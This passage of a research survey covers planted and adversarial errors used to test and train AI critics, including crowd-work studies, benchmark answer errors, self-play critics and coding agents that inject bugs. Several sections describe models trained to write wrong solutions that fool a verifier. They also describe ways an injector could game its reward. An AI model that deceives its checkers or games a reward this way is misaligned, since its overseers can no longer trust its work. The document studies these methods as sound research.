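With these rules, 27% of the pages that workers submitted for the hate-speech filter exposed an error. Inspectors found errors in 9% of a random sample, even though the sample included extra pages that the software had classified with low confidence. For an adult-content filter, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the software had classified an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence.

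Attenberg and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the errors that workers had found. These did well on other errors found by workers but poorly on errors from the random sample, and classifiers trained on the random sample did poorly on the workers' errors. They concluded that workers had discovered whole areas that the software missed and that sampling would not have reached. That is plausible, but a worker who finds one profitable kind of page also has reason to submit more like it, which would also make the workers' errors resemble one another. It remained unclear how to use such errors to improve the software.

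### Whether such data helps on ordinary questions

Bartolo and colleagues examined that question with reading comprehension. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $2 for a task of up to five questions that a model answered incorrectly, and let them keep trying until they succeeded. Workers wrote questions against three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They succeeded in 59% of attempts against BiDAF and 44% against RoBERTa. A task took about nine minutes on average against BiDAF and eleven to twelve against the others, so pay fell from roughly $13 an hour to $10.

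The researchers used 10,000 questions from each contest as training data. They tested the resulting models on ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard collection whose writers had no model to beat. RoBERTa's scores, measured by the overlap between its answers and the right ones, were as follows:

| Training questions | 10,000 questions alone | Added to about 87,600 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
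| Ordinary questions only | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 86.7 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 86.5 |

Models trained only on questions written to beat a stronger model did worse on ordinary questions. Mixing those questions with ordinary ones in training did no harm and greatly improved results on hard questions. RoBERTa's score on questions written to beat it rose from 26.7 to 45.9 when the researchers added questions of the same kind to its training data.

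The ordinary questions in this comparison came from an earlier project, whose workers might have differed in other ways. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, addressed this problem by assigning workers to groups at random. The 741 workers wrote questions about passages from the same pool. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Everyone was paid $0.75 for five questions. The first two groups also received $0.15 for each question that the model got wrong, so a worker could double the fee.

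Kaushik and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of questions from the different groups and tested them on 12 other collections. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on the ordinary questions than when trained on those written to fool it, and by more than ten percentage points on six of them. The questions written to fool models mainly helped on other tests designed the same way. Adding them to existing training data brought no clear benefit over adding ordinary questions. Bartolo and colleagues got a more favourable result with a larger ordinary collection.

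Keeping only the questions that fooled the model caused part of the damage. On a collection of biomedical questions, BERT answered 35.1% exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 30.3% after training on a random selection of questions from people trying to fool it, and 23.5% after training on only the questions that succeeded. An employer who builds a collection from errors that earned the evasion payment makes the same selection.

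Among the questions that fooled BERT in one test set, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large set of ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and that workers noticed this and stopped asking about them.

Random assignment makes this study the best available evidence on what happens when people earn money by fooling a model. However, only the workers offered a bonus could see a model respond, so the study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The models were also small by current standards, and a narrow set of examples might harm a modern critic less. But CriticGPT tends to omit types of error that were rare among its planted bugs, which suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared.

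### Experts against stronger models

Fooling a model has since become work for experts. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that in the spring of 2025, mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem they devised that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, 50,000 times the bonus that Kaushik and colleagues paid. The problems were for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Epoch AI. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley trying to finish the set and found ten problems that the model could not solve.

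Errors that a checker misses become scarcer as models improve. A linguistics expert who helped train OpenAI's models told The Information, in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), that he used to find three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do. With GPT-5 he found one or two. With a fixed bonus per task, his income from these tasks would have fallen by more than half, so the employer has to raise the payment or accept fewer errors. Newer models also stop missing errors that earlier ones missed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved 13% of the hardest tier, a record at the time.

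Expert writers can still make a test harder. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), a benchmark on quantum computing, models scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on questions written by experts than on those extracted by a language model. The result concerns who wrote the questions, so it is better evidence for hiring experts than for paying them when a checker misses their errors.

### Errors that turn out not to be errors

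If someone inserts a harmless change and presents it as an error, a good checker will usually leave it alone, which looks like a miss. A good model also appears to miss when it contradicts a wrong official answer to an exam question. Invalid errors like these therefore build up in a collection of misses.

Suppose inserters submit 100 errors, of which five are invalid, and the checker misses 10% of the 95 real ones. The misses are then about 9.5 real errors and the five invalid ones, so about a third are invalid. If a better checker misses only 2% of the real errors, the invalid share rises to 72%. The validity check may therefore need to be much stricter as the checker improves.

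The bonus adds to the problem. If the judge mistakenly accepts 30% of invalid errors and the checker never reports them, an invalid error earns $3 on average, compared with $2 for a typical real error.

Bartolo and colleagues saw a modest version of the pattern. They counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer. The share that passed fell from 88% for questions written to beat BiDAF to 83% for those written to beat RoBERTa. Some of the failed questions were probably valid but hard. The researchers removed failed questions from the test sets but did not run this check on the training questions.

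Humanity's Last Exam had a more serious problem. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes a later audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers, and blamed the incentive used to build the exam. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" questions are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse relied partly on its own AI agent, and published papers can be wrong, but neither point easily explains such a high figure.

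FrontierMath had the same trouble despite more careful vetting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, after a long review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that 42% had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and deleted 12.

Epoch corrected or deleted 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the easier tiers (43%). These counts do not establish that the $7,500 reward caused the errors, and the difficulty of checking research-level mathematics may matter as much. Grading can also fail when the problem is sound. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault in the grading program, found in January 2026, that had affected the scores on one problem.

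### Ambiguity and repetition

Some disputes have no clear answer. The library function described earlier charges 50 cents for each day after a grace period. Suppose an inserter makes it skip days when the library is closed and calls this an error. The instructions don't mention closed days, so a critic that accepts the change may have read them differently. In the FutureHouse audit, the verdict on about a fifth of the answers depended on interpretation, according to Ríos.

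The employer can require inserters to say in advance which instruction their error violates, and can refuse the bonus if the output is correct under a reasonable reading of the instructions. These rules settle most disputes, but they also exclude a common kind of natural error, since models often misread vague requests.

Repetition is harder to prevent because it pays so well. An inserter might need half an hour to discover that a critic overlooks mistakes in time zones, but only five minutes to write each further example. At an average of $7 each, these earn the inserter $84 an hour. Kaushik and colleagues told workers not to ask about the structure of a passage, but one still asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". Reviewers removed most such questions, but a few remained.

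Raters can also learn to recognize a repeated template, and 50 errors planted with it are little more useful as a measurement than one. The employer can reduce the bonus for each further error of the same kind if someone compares the submissions. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law derive simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, and ask workers for cases that break the rules. An employer could direct inserters' efforts in the same way by giving each of them a different rule.

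### Keeping planted errors close to natural ones

Quotas are the most direct remedy for drift. If a third of a model's known mistakes are wrong boundary conditions, the employer makes that category a third of the planted errors it buys. The separate tasks in *Beat the Machine* worked like quotas and stopped workers from supplying only the easier kind of mistake. But an inserter still earns more for an obscure boundary error than for a typical one, so drift continues within each category. The employer also needs a record of natural errors to set the quotas, and that record omits errors nobody has noticed.

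Paying for realism addresses the drift within a category. Suppose a reviewer rates how likely the model would be to make each error unprompted, and the employer multiplies the bonus by that rating. The typical error, rated 0.9, now earns $1.80 on average, and the obscure one, rated 0.2, earns $1.40. The typical error earns more only because the ratings differ by a larger factor than the miss rates do. If the obscure error were rated 0.3, it would earn $2.10, again more than the typical one. Reviewers may not be able to judge realism that finely, and none of the three crowd-work studies tried this method.

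It may be easier to limit what the inserter can change. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, which keeps the subject matter ordinary. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points to recent methods for generating questions that exploit a model's weaknesses and still read naturally. Natural wording removes some tells, but the question may still be about something hardly anyone asks about.

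A changing pool of checkers protects against errors that one model misses only because of its quirks, and Bartolo and colleagues recommend using several models for this reason. If the employer draws one checker at random for each error, the expected payments remain $2 for the typical error and $7 for the obscure one. But if three checkers must all miss the error, and their misses are independent, the expected payments fall to 8 cents and $3.43. The ratio grows from 3.5 to 43, so a rule meant to exclude flukes would leave almost no typical errors.

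The last remedy is to drop the bonus, pay a flat rate and have someone review the work. *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, a recruiting page for Outlier, which Scale AI owns, advertises an average of $20 to $50 an hour. Hourly pay gives inserters no reason to prefer obscure errors, but also little reason to look for difficult ones, so reviewers have to reject lazy work.

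The experiment by Kaushik and colleagues favours this approach for training data, because models trained on questions from workers without a bonus did better on most other collections. A bonus is still useful for testing a checker that already catches nearly all typical errors. An employer can use it to buy a set of hard errors, report recall on that set separately, and use typical errors for any estimate of how many natural errors remain.

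### When the inserter and the rater cooperate

A rater may know the inserter who wrote the planted errors. Suppose the inserter earns $10 for each error the rater misses, and the rater earns $4 for each one reported. The inserter can offer the rater $5 not to report an error. The rater then makes $5 instead of $4, the inserter keeps $5 instead of nothing, and the employer concludes the error was hard to find.

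If the amounts are reversed, the inserter earns more by telling the rater where the error is and sharing the $10 payment for catching it. The employer then concludes that the rater is excellent. If the payments are equal, the pair can't earn more in total by rigging the result, although a hint still saves the rater the work of searching.

The basic precaution is to keep the people who write errors apart from the people who judge them. Attenberg and colleagues recruited the workers who submitted pages through Mechanical Turk and the judges through a different site, oDesk, partly to prevent gaming. For their experiments, however, they used student interns as judges. An employer can also conceal names and assign errors to judges at random.

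A critic's developer may have seen the answers to the problems used to test it. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems signed confidentiality agreements and discussed the problems only through the messaging app Signal, because problems sent by ordinary email might have ended up in a model's training data. Yet OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests, commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI has access to all of those problems and solutions except for a set of 50. This access doesn't prove misuse, but outsiders can use the 50 withheld problems to check for it, since a model trained on the others should do noticeably worse on these.

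Employers can look for bribed raters in a similar way, by comparing each rater's recall on errors from different inserters. If a rater normally misses 20% of typical errors but misses all ten from one colleague, the probability of doing so by chance is about one in ten million. But if the colleague writes obscure errors that raters miss 70% of the time, the probability is nearly 3%, so in a large workforce this would happen too often by chance to prove bribery.

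## Self-play: one model hides errors and another finds them

McAleese and colleagues had suggested training models to insert errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to insert errors and another to find them. In this method, called Self-Play Critic, a "sneaky generator" turns a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and a critic judges the step. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

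Researchers call this kind of training self-play, and the program AlphaZero used it to master chess and Go from the rules alone. The rules of chess determine who has won, but Chen and colleagues first had to establish whether an altered step was really wrong.

### One altered step

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then adds 10% tax. A solver (a model that works out the answer) has found that the sale price is $60. Its next step is "The tax is 10% of $60, or $6." The generator picks one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step as "The tax is 10% of $80, or $8."

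Before the critic sees this step, the solver finishes the problem several times each from the original step and the altered one. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The error is valid if the solver answers $66 on all four tries from the original step and $68 on all four from the altered one. If the solver corrects the slip even once and answers $66, the error is invalid and the generator loses.

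| What happens | Generator | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The altered step fails the validity test | −1 | does not see the step |
| The altered step is valid and the critic accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| The altered step is valid and the critic rejects it | −1 | +1 |
| The critic accepts an unaltered, correct step | no reward | positive |
| The critic rejects an unaltered, correct step | no reward | negative |

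The critic writes a short analysis that ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect. The reward depends on the verdict, so a critic that rejected the altered step because it misread the tax rate would still win.

### Solver success as a test of validity

The test replaces the neutral judge an employer needs when people write the errors. It requires the right answer to each problem, but nobody has to judge individual steps. Chen and colleagues found it important to train the generator on its failures. After two rounds of play, 33.6% of its alterations stopped a solver from succeeding, up from 21.5% at the start. Without the failures in the first round's training, the figure fell to 12.1%.

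The test can misclassify some steps because it measures their consequences. It discards every error from which the solver recovers, including slips that a critic ought to report. It can also count a correct step as an error if the step leads the solver into a dead end. Chance can also make a harmless step look like an error. If a harmless but confusing step leaves the solver with a 20% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts will all fail 41% of the time. At a 50% chance, they will all fail 6% of the time.

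### The training samples

At the start, the critic missed 20.6% of the valid errors, and only about 4% of all the generator's attempts produced a valid error that the critic missed. Because these successes were rare, Chen and colleagues balanced the training data. In each round, the generator learned from 2,000 invalid errors, 2,000 valid ones that the critic caught, and 2,000 valid ones that it missed.

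The critic learned from 6,400 verdicts in the first round and 6,800 in the second, half of them right and half wrong. Chen and colleagues collected four critiques of each altered step and paired right verdicts with wrong ones on the same step. With these pairs, the critic reached 76.8% accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of natural errors, compared with 75.0% without them.

Unaltered steps keep the critic from winning by always answering "incorrect". If half the steps are correct and the critic gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, always answering "incorrect" scores zero on average. If 70% of the steps are altered, it scores an average of 0.4 per step.

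After one round, the critic was more likely to reject a step, whether it was correct or wrong. On another test, it rejected 86.1% of the wrong steps, up from 74.2%, but accepted only 59.4% of the correct ones, down from 67.8%. The second round brought the two rates close together again, with 76.9% of wrong steps rejected and 74.8% of correct ones accepted.

### An older critic against a newer generator

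For the second round, Chen and colleagues first matched the updated generator with the updated critic. The generator won only 13.2% of these games, and training on them lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then matched the updated generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They retrained the original critic on the games from both rounds, and its accuracy reached 77.7%.

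Chen and colleagues compare this to chess players, who improve most against opponents of similar strength. The number of useful pairs may be part of the explanation. If every error were equally hard, four critiques of the same error would include both right and wrong verdicts 78% of the time for a critic that missed 32.5% of errors, and 43% of the time for one that missed 13.2%.

They compared the two pairings on ProcessBench, so choosing between them probably raised the final score there a little. The results on the other two benchmarks are less affected by this.

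### Results on natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on errors that models had made on their own and people had labeled. The first test used 3,400 steps from ProcessBench, written by 12 models. The second used steps from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of 800,000 human-labeled steps written by models. The third used steps from DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models. Half of the steps in each test were correct, so a checker that always objected would score 50%.

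| Checker | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the untrained base model | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on human labels | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| Self-Play Critic before any games | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Self-Play Critic after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

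The gains after self-play are good evidence of transfer, especially on ProcessBench and DeltaBench, which contain errors by models that took no part in the games. However, both players first learned from human-labelled steps in PRM800K. The generator trained on 13,000 examples based on pairs of right and wrong steps, and the critic trained on 21,800 critiques that Chen and colleagues had checked against the human labels. This initial training raised accuracy on PRM800K by 18.2 points, and the games added 4.8. On ProcessBench the two gains were closer, at 8.0 and 6.9 points.

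Chen and colleagues don't report results for a critic trained with the same reinforcement learning on more of PRM800K's natural errors. We therefore can't tell whether invented errors were better training material than additional natural ones, or only easier to obtain.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On PRM800K, recall rose by 2.7 points over the two rounds, while the share of correct steps the critic accepted rose by 7.0 points. On DeltaBench, that share rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, but recall fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, so the critic missed more natural errors than it had before the games. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, these changes raise precision from 54% to 62%. The rewards on correct steps may have mattered as much as the planted errors.

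Chen and colleagues also had the critic check solutions as solvers wrote them. When it rejected a step, the solver tried again, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0% to 83.0%. Taking the majority answer from five solutions did about as well without a critic, at 55.6% and 82.0%. Combining the two gave 62.8% and 85.2%, slightly better than combining the vote with the Qwen model trained on human labels (60.4% and 84.6%).

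On the harder AIME 2024, the combination raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 16.7% with voting alone to 23.3%, a difference of two problems on the 30-problem exam. For a distilled DeepSeek model, checking each step without a vote lowered the AIME score from 53.8% to 52.6%.

### Errors that only one critic misses

The generator gets the same +1 for an error that most checkers would miss as for one that exploits a quirk of its opponent. Chen and colleagues limited the second kind indirectly, by penalising the generator for moving far from what it had first learned from natural errors and by stopping after two rounds. The gains on outside benchmarks suggest that quirks didn't dominate in that time, though they might have in a longer contest.

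*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained its critic on errors from both current and earlier generators, so that it would still catch old errors after learning new ones. The other half of the critic's training data was correct steps. A program compared each altered step's wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution to determine whether the step was wrong. This check could mislabel an unusual but correct step as an error.

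Juneja and colleagues' generator receives +1 for an error that the critic misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. Chen and colleagues' rewards differ in giving −1 for a caught error. Suppose subtle changes produce a real error 40% of the time and the critic misses half of these errors, while blunt changes produce one 90% of the time and the critic misses a fifth. Under Chen and colleagues' rewards, subtle changes earn −0.60 on average and blunt ones −0.64, which slightly favours subtle changes. Under Juneja and colleagues' rewards, the averages are −0.40 and +0.08, which favours blunt ones. Dropping the penalty for caught errors can therefore keep training from pushing a generator towards obscure errors.

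Juneja and colleagues report that solvers working with their critic scored 3.4 points higher on average than with the strongest rival method. This figure needs caution because, for one solver, Gemma-3-27B, they list an average gain of 12.6 points over the rival ReST-MCTS, although no gain on any of the five tests exceeds 6.4 points. The scores also measure how many problems the solvers got right, which is indirect evidence of how many errors the critic found.

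### Deceptive solutions and deceptive criticism

Chen and colleagues drew on an earlier game from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In that game, a strong model, the prover, writes whole solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a weaker verifier scores them. The prover sometimes has to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and sometimes a wrong one that fools it.

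Kirchner and colleagues aimed to make a model's solutions easier to check, but found a tension between this and the model's performance. Their game relies on labels that show which solutions are correct, so it needs no separate test of each step. However, the verifier's score doesn't show where a solution went wrong.

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the deception in the criticism instead. In its critic-discernment game, a prover answers a problem. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake, and if it is right, a misleading critic invents one. The prover has to decide whether to change its answer without knowing which critic it faces.

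The misleading critic in effect raises false alarms, and it wins if the prover abandons a right answer. The helpful critic wins if the prover corrects a wrong answer. The prover is rewarded for ending with the right answer, and receives more if it had that answer from the start.

Playing this game made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better at finding natural errors. Wang and colleagues tested it on 400 steps from its own solutions, half of them wrong according to GPT-4o. On MATH500 problems, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.5%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 64.4 to 71.4. Training the model only on its own correct solutions raised the F1 score to 67.4, so that training alone could account for three of the seven points. Chen and colleagues' study has no such comparison.

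The prover needed both critics. It had an F1 score of 69.7 when trained with only the misleading critic and 68.9 with only the helpful one. Both versions also made their answers worse overall when asked to recheck them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prover trained with a single critic learns either to trust all criticism or to ignore it.

### Coding agents that plant bugs and repair them

Researchers who train coding agents, which edit and run software by themselves, usually reward the second player for repairing a planted bug. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both injector and solver. The injector breaks a working project and removes tests that would expose the damage. The solver receives the removed tests as a description of what the code should do, and earns +1 if its repair passes all the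 tests and −1 if not.

The software's own tests settle whether a bug is valid. Some must fail after the change, and undoing the change in any one file must make at least one of them pass again. The injector receives −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 if all or none of the repair attempts succeed. Otherwise its reward is

1 − 1.8 × share of repair attempts that succeed

If one of eight repair attempts succeeds, the injector earns 0.775. It earns 0.1 if four succeed and −0.575 if seven do. Unlike Chen and colleagues' generator, which wins when its errors are missed, this injector loses if no attempt repairs its bug.

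The trained model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems, so its skill at repairing planted bugs carried over to problems it hadn't created. Surprisingly, an injector rewarded only for valid bugs did almost as well as one also rewarded for difficulty. The injector's instructions mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes and the solver learned least. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and mixing such removals with reversals of past changes worked best.

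Wei and colleagues also describe how an injector could earn a high reward without teaching the solver anything. By their calculation, its reward is highest when about 20% of repairs succeed. It could make the program fail at random four times in five, then scramble the code so that the solver can't find the cause. It could also stick to one narrow kind of problem and adjust the difficulty, just as a mathematics generator could set longer and longer multiplications. They recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and ending the injector's training before it can discover such strategies.

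Some drift appears in practice. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to plant and repair bugs in short programs. The model's success at repairing bugs from other sources rose at first and then declined, most clearly for bugs that people had written or edited.

They then added a reward for bugs that resembled a set of 900 reference bugs, which they also mixed into the repair training. The reward is an automated version of paying human inserters for realism. The average repair rate rose from about 29% with ordinary self-play to about 36%. For bugs made by language models it rose from about 11% to 22%, and for bugs made by humans it rose by 3.4 points.

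The human-written bugs in this test are also planted errors, because Choi and colleagues had people insert them into correct programs. The language models made their bugs while trying to solve the tasks, so those errors are natural.

Many planted bugs also teach the solver nothing. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 63 injected bugs four times each. The model failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded on every attempt on three. Only the other 13, with both successes and failures, were useful for reinforcement learning. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, and Liang and colleagues used successful repairs like these as examples for the weaker model. They also rewarded the injector for bugs useful to the weaker model at its current level.

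After two further rounds, the weaker model solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. When Liang and colleagues reran Wei and colleagues' method, it reached 29.1%, a much smaller gain than Wei and colleagues had reported. The rerun used a different model and started from only 101 software problems.

In all three coding studies, the solver gets a program already identified as broken, along with tests or their output. It never has to decide whether working code contains a bug, so it can't raise a false alarm. These results support transfer in repair but not in ordinary code review, where the reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong.

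### Deliberate and accidental bugs

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 planted deliberately with bugs that it caused by accident. To get the first kind, they told the agent to introduce subtle bugs. To get the second, they asked it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed.

The accidental bugs were of many types, in proportions similar to those of bugs from human edits. The deliberate ones mostly involved inconsistent records or unintended changes to shared data. However, the instructions for deliberate bugs had suggested several errors of this kind, so a different prompt might have produced more variety.

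The deliberate bugs were closer in size to real bugs. They changed 1.3 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 4.2 for the accidental ones, whose changes included a whole new feature. The size difference may help explain why the accidental bugs were harder for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones, and GPT-5 repaired 53.4% and 67.8%. The weaker GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs, repairing 18.5% of them and 13.4% of the deliberate ones.

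Sonwane and colleagues then trained a model that already solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on about 1,200 successful repairs of accidental bugs raised its score to 51.9%, but training on repairs of deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. The two-point difference is about the typical standard error that Wei and colleagues give for a comparison on this benchmark, though Sonwane and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise somewhat. With a smaller model, the same kind of training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, though reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

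Sonwane and colleagues gave the model a written report of each bug, so their comparison covers only repair. They did not test whether accidental bugs would also train a better critic. Wei and colleagues also used some accidental errors, turning the solver's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix.

Planted errors have also failed to teach models to correct themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with three small models on multiplication and sudoku. The researchers inserted one to four wrong steps into 20% of the training solutions, and followed each with an exclamation that recognised the error and then the correct step. They trained the models to recognise and correct the wrong steps, but not to write them. More elaborate ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help either.

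## Bug detectors that succeed on injected bugs and fail on real code

Before large language models could review code, researchers trained smaller neural networks to find bugs. Natural bugs were scarce, so most researchers injected bugs into working programs and trained the networks on those. The networks were more than 90% accurate on test programs with bugs injected in the same way. On real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct, and for one detector only 2% were. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) tries to explain the difference.

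They studied three types of bug: a wrong variable, a wrong operator (such as "less than" for "at most"), and two function arguments in the wrong order. Their detector found a real wrong-variable bug in imgaug, a library for altering images. A function that shifts a picture checks the horizontal distance when it should check the vertical one.

The main network had 340 million parameters and could process about a page of code at a time. It predicted whether a function had a bug, located the faulty word or symbol, and proposed a replacement. Its scores are little evidence of how current language models perform, but the experiment separates two causes of failure that later studies often conflate.

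### The kind of bug and its rarity

He et al. first tested a detector of wrong-variable bugs on a set of functions, half of which contained an injected bug, and it scored almost perfectly. They then replaced the 336 injected bugs with 336 natural ones that programmers had fixed in public projects. Recall fell by 56%, but precision fell by only 7%, because the bug-free functions were unchanged and produced the same false alarms. Finally, they increased the number of bug-free functions to 61,539, and precision fell to 3%.

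Recall fell even though the natural bugs had the same form as the injected ones. He et al. collected only natural bugs that their injection rules could have produced. The main difference was where the bugs occurred. The injection program chose places at random, but people confuse variables for particular reasons, such as copying a check and forgetting to change the name, which is probably what happened in the imgaug function.

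The collapse in precision has a different cause, and it would have happened even if the injected bugs had been perfect imitations. If *s* is the share of functions that contain a bug, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound functions that the detector flags, then

precision = recall × s / (recall × s + false alarm rate × (1 − s))

The published results for a wrong-variable detector trained only on injected bugs imply a recall of about 35% on natural bugs and a false alarm rate of about 5.4%. With both rates fixed, this is what the detector would report in 100,000 functions:

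| Share of functions with a bug | Bugs found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 17,500 | 2,700 | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 3,500 | 4,860 | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 350 | 5,346 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 5,395 | 0.6% |

Bugs may be even rarer in real code, since He and colleagues cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. If one function in 1,000 has a bug, the false alarm rate would have to fall roughly 150-fold, to about 0.035%, for half of the warnings to be right.

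The same arithmetic applies to the critics in the self-play studies. On human-labelled mathematical steps, the Self-Play Critic rejected about 77% of the wrong steps and 25% of the correct ones. Half of the steps in that test were wrong, so its precision was 75%. If only one step in 20 were wrong, its precision would be 14%. An employer who plants errors at a high rate can use the formula to predict precision at a lower rate, if the checker behaves the same way at both. A fixed program does, but people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

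### Training on injected bugs, then on real ones

He and colleagues addressed this by training each detector in two phases. The first used about 150,000 functions with an injected bug and the same number without one. The second used only a few hundred natural bugs, mixed with 73,000 to 119,000 bug-free functions, so that the detector also learned how rare bugs are. For comparison, they trained other detectors with equally rare injected bugs in the second phase.

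They tested all of these on natural bugs from projects that they had kept out of the training data. The counts in this table follow from their published percentages:

| Bug type | Training | Warnings | Bugs found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable (336 bugs) | Injected only | about 3,470 | 119 | 3% | 35% |
| Wrong variable | Injected, then rare injected | 59 | 21 | 36% | 6% |
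| Wrong variable | Injected, then rare natural | 71 | 46 | 65% | 14% |
| Wrong operator (491 bugs) | Injected only | about 2,490 | 241 | 10% | 49% |
| Wrong operator | Injected, then rare injected | 108 | 29 | 27% | 6% |
| Wrong operator | Injected, then rare natural | 413 | 216 | 52% | 44% |
| Swapped arguments (246 bugs) | Injected only | about 7,500 | 98 | 1% | 40% |
| Swapped arguments | Injected, then rare injected | 43 | 19 | 44% | 8% |
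| Swapped arguments | Injected, then rare natural | 19 | 14 | 74% | 6% |

Training on data in which bugs were rare made the detectors flag code less readily, even when the bugs were injected. Further training on natural bugs improved precision for all three bug types. The approach worked best for wrong operators, where the detector gave a sixth as many warnings and still found nearly as many bugs. For wrong variables, it missed more than half of the bugs it had found before, and for swapped arguments it missed most of them.

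Raising the confidence threshold for warnings can also make a detector more cautious without it learning anything new. He et al. therefore compared the detectors across the full range of thresholds. For wrong variables and wrong operators, average precision was three to four times as high with the two-phase method as with training on injected bugs alone. For swapped arguments, the method had no clear advantage, so its high precision on these bugs in the table may come mostly from giving few warnings.

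Injected bugs were still useful. When He and colleagues trained detectors on the natural bugs alone, those for wrong variables and swapped arguments gave no warnings, and the one for wrong operators found 26% of the bugs instead of 44%. Training on both kinds in a single phase also worked badly, with precision of 2% to 13%, because the injected bugs far outnumbered the natural ones.

They then ran the detectors on the latest versions of more than 1,000 projects and inspected 100 warnings of each type. Fifty of the wrong-variable warnings identified bugs, 10 identified lesser faults such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Only six of the wrong-operator warnings identified bugs, while 80 flagged code that worked but broke Python's conventions. The detector had learned to flag such code because its training data included programmers' corrections of it as "natural bugs". After they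 filtered out the most common of these convention warnings, 37 of another 100 wrong-operator warnings identified bugs.

For swapped arguments, 17 of the 100 warnings were bugs and 80 were false alarms, far below the 74% precision on the test. Most of the false alarms involved project-specific functions that the detector had never seen. A test built from natural bugs can therefore also overstate a detector's precision.

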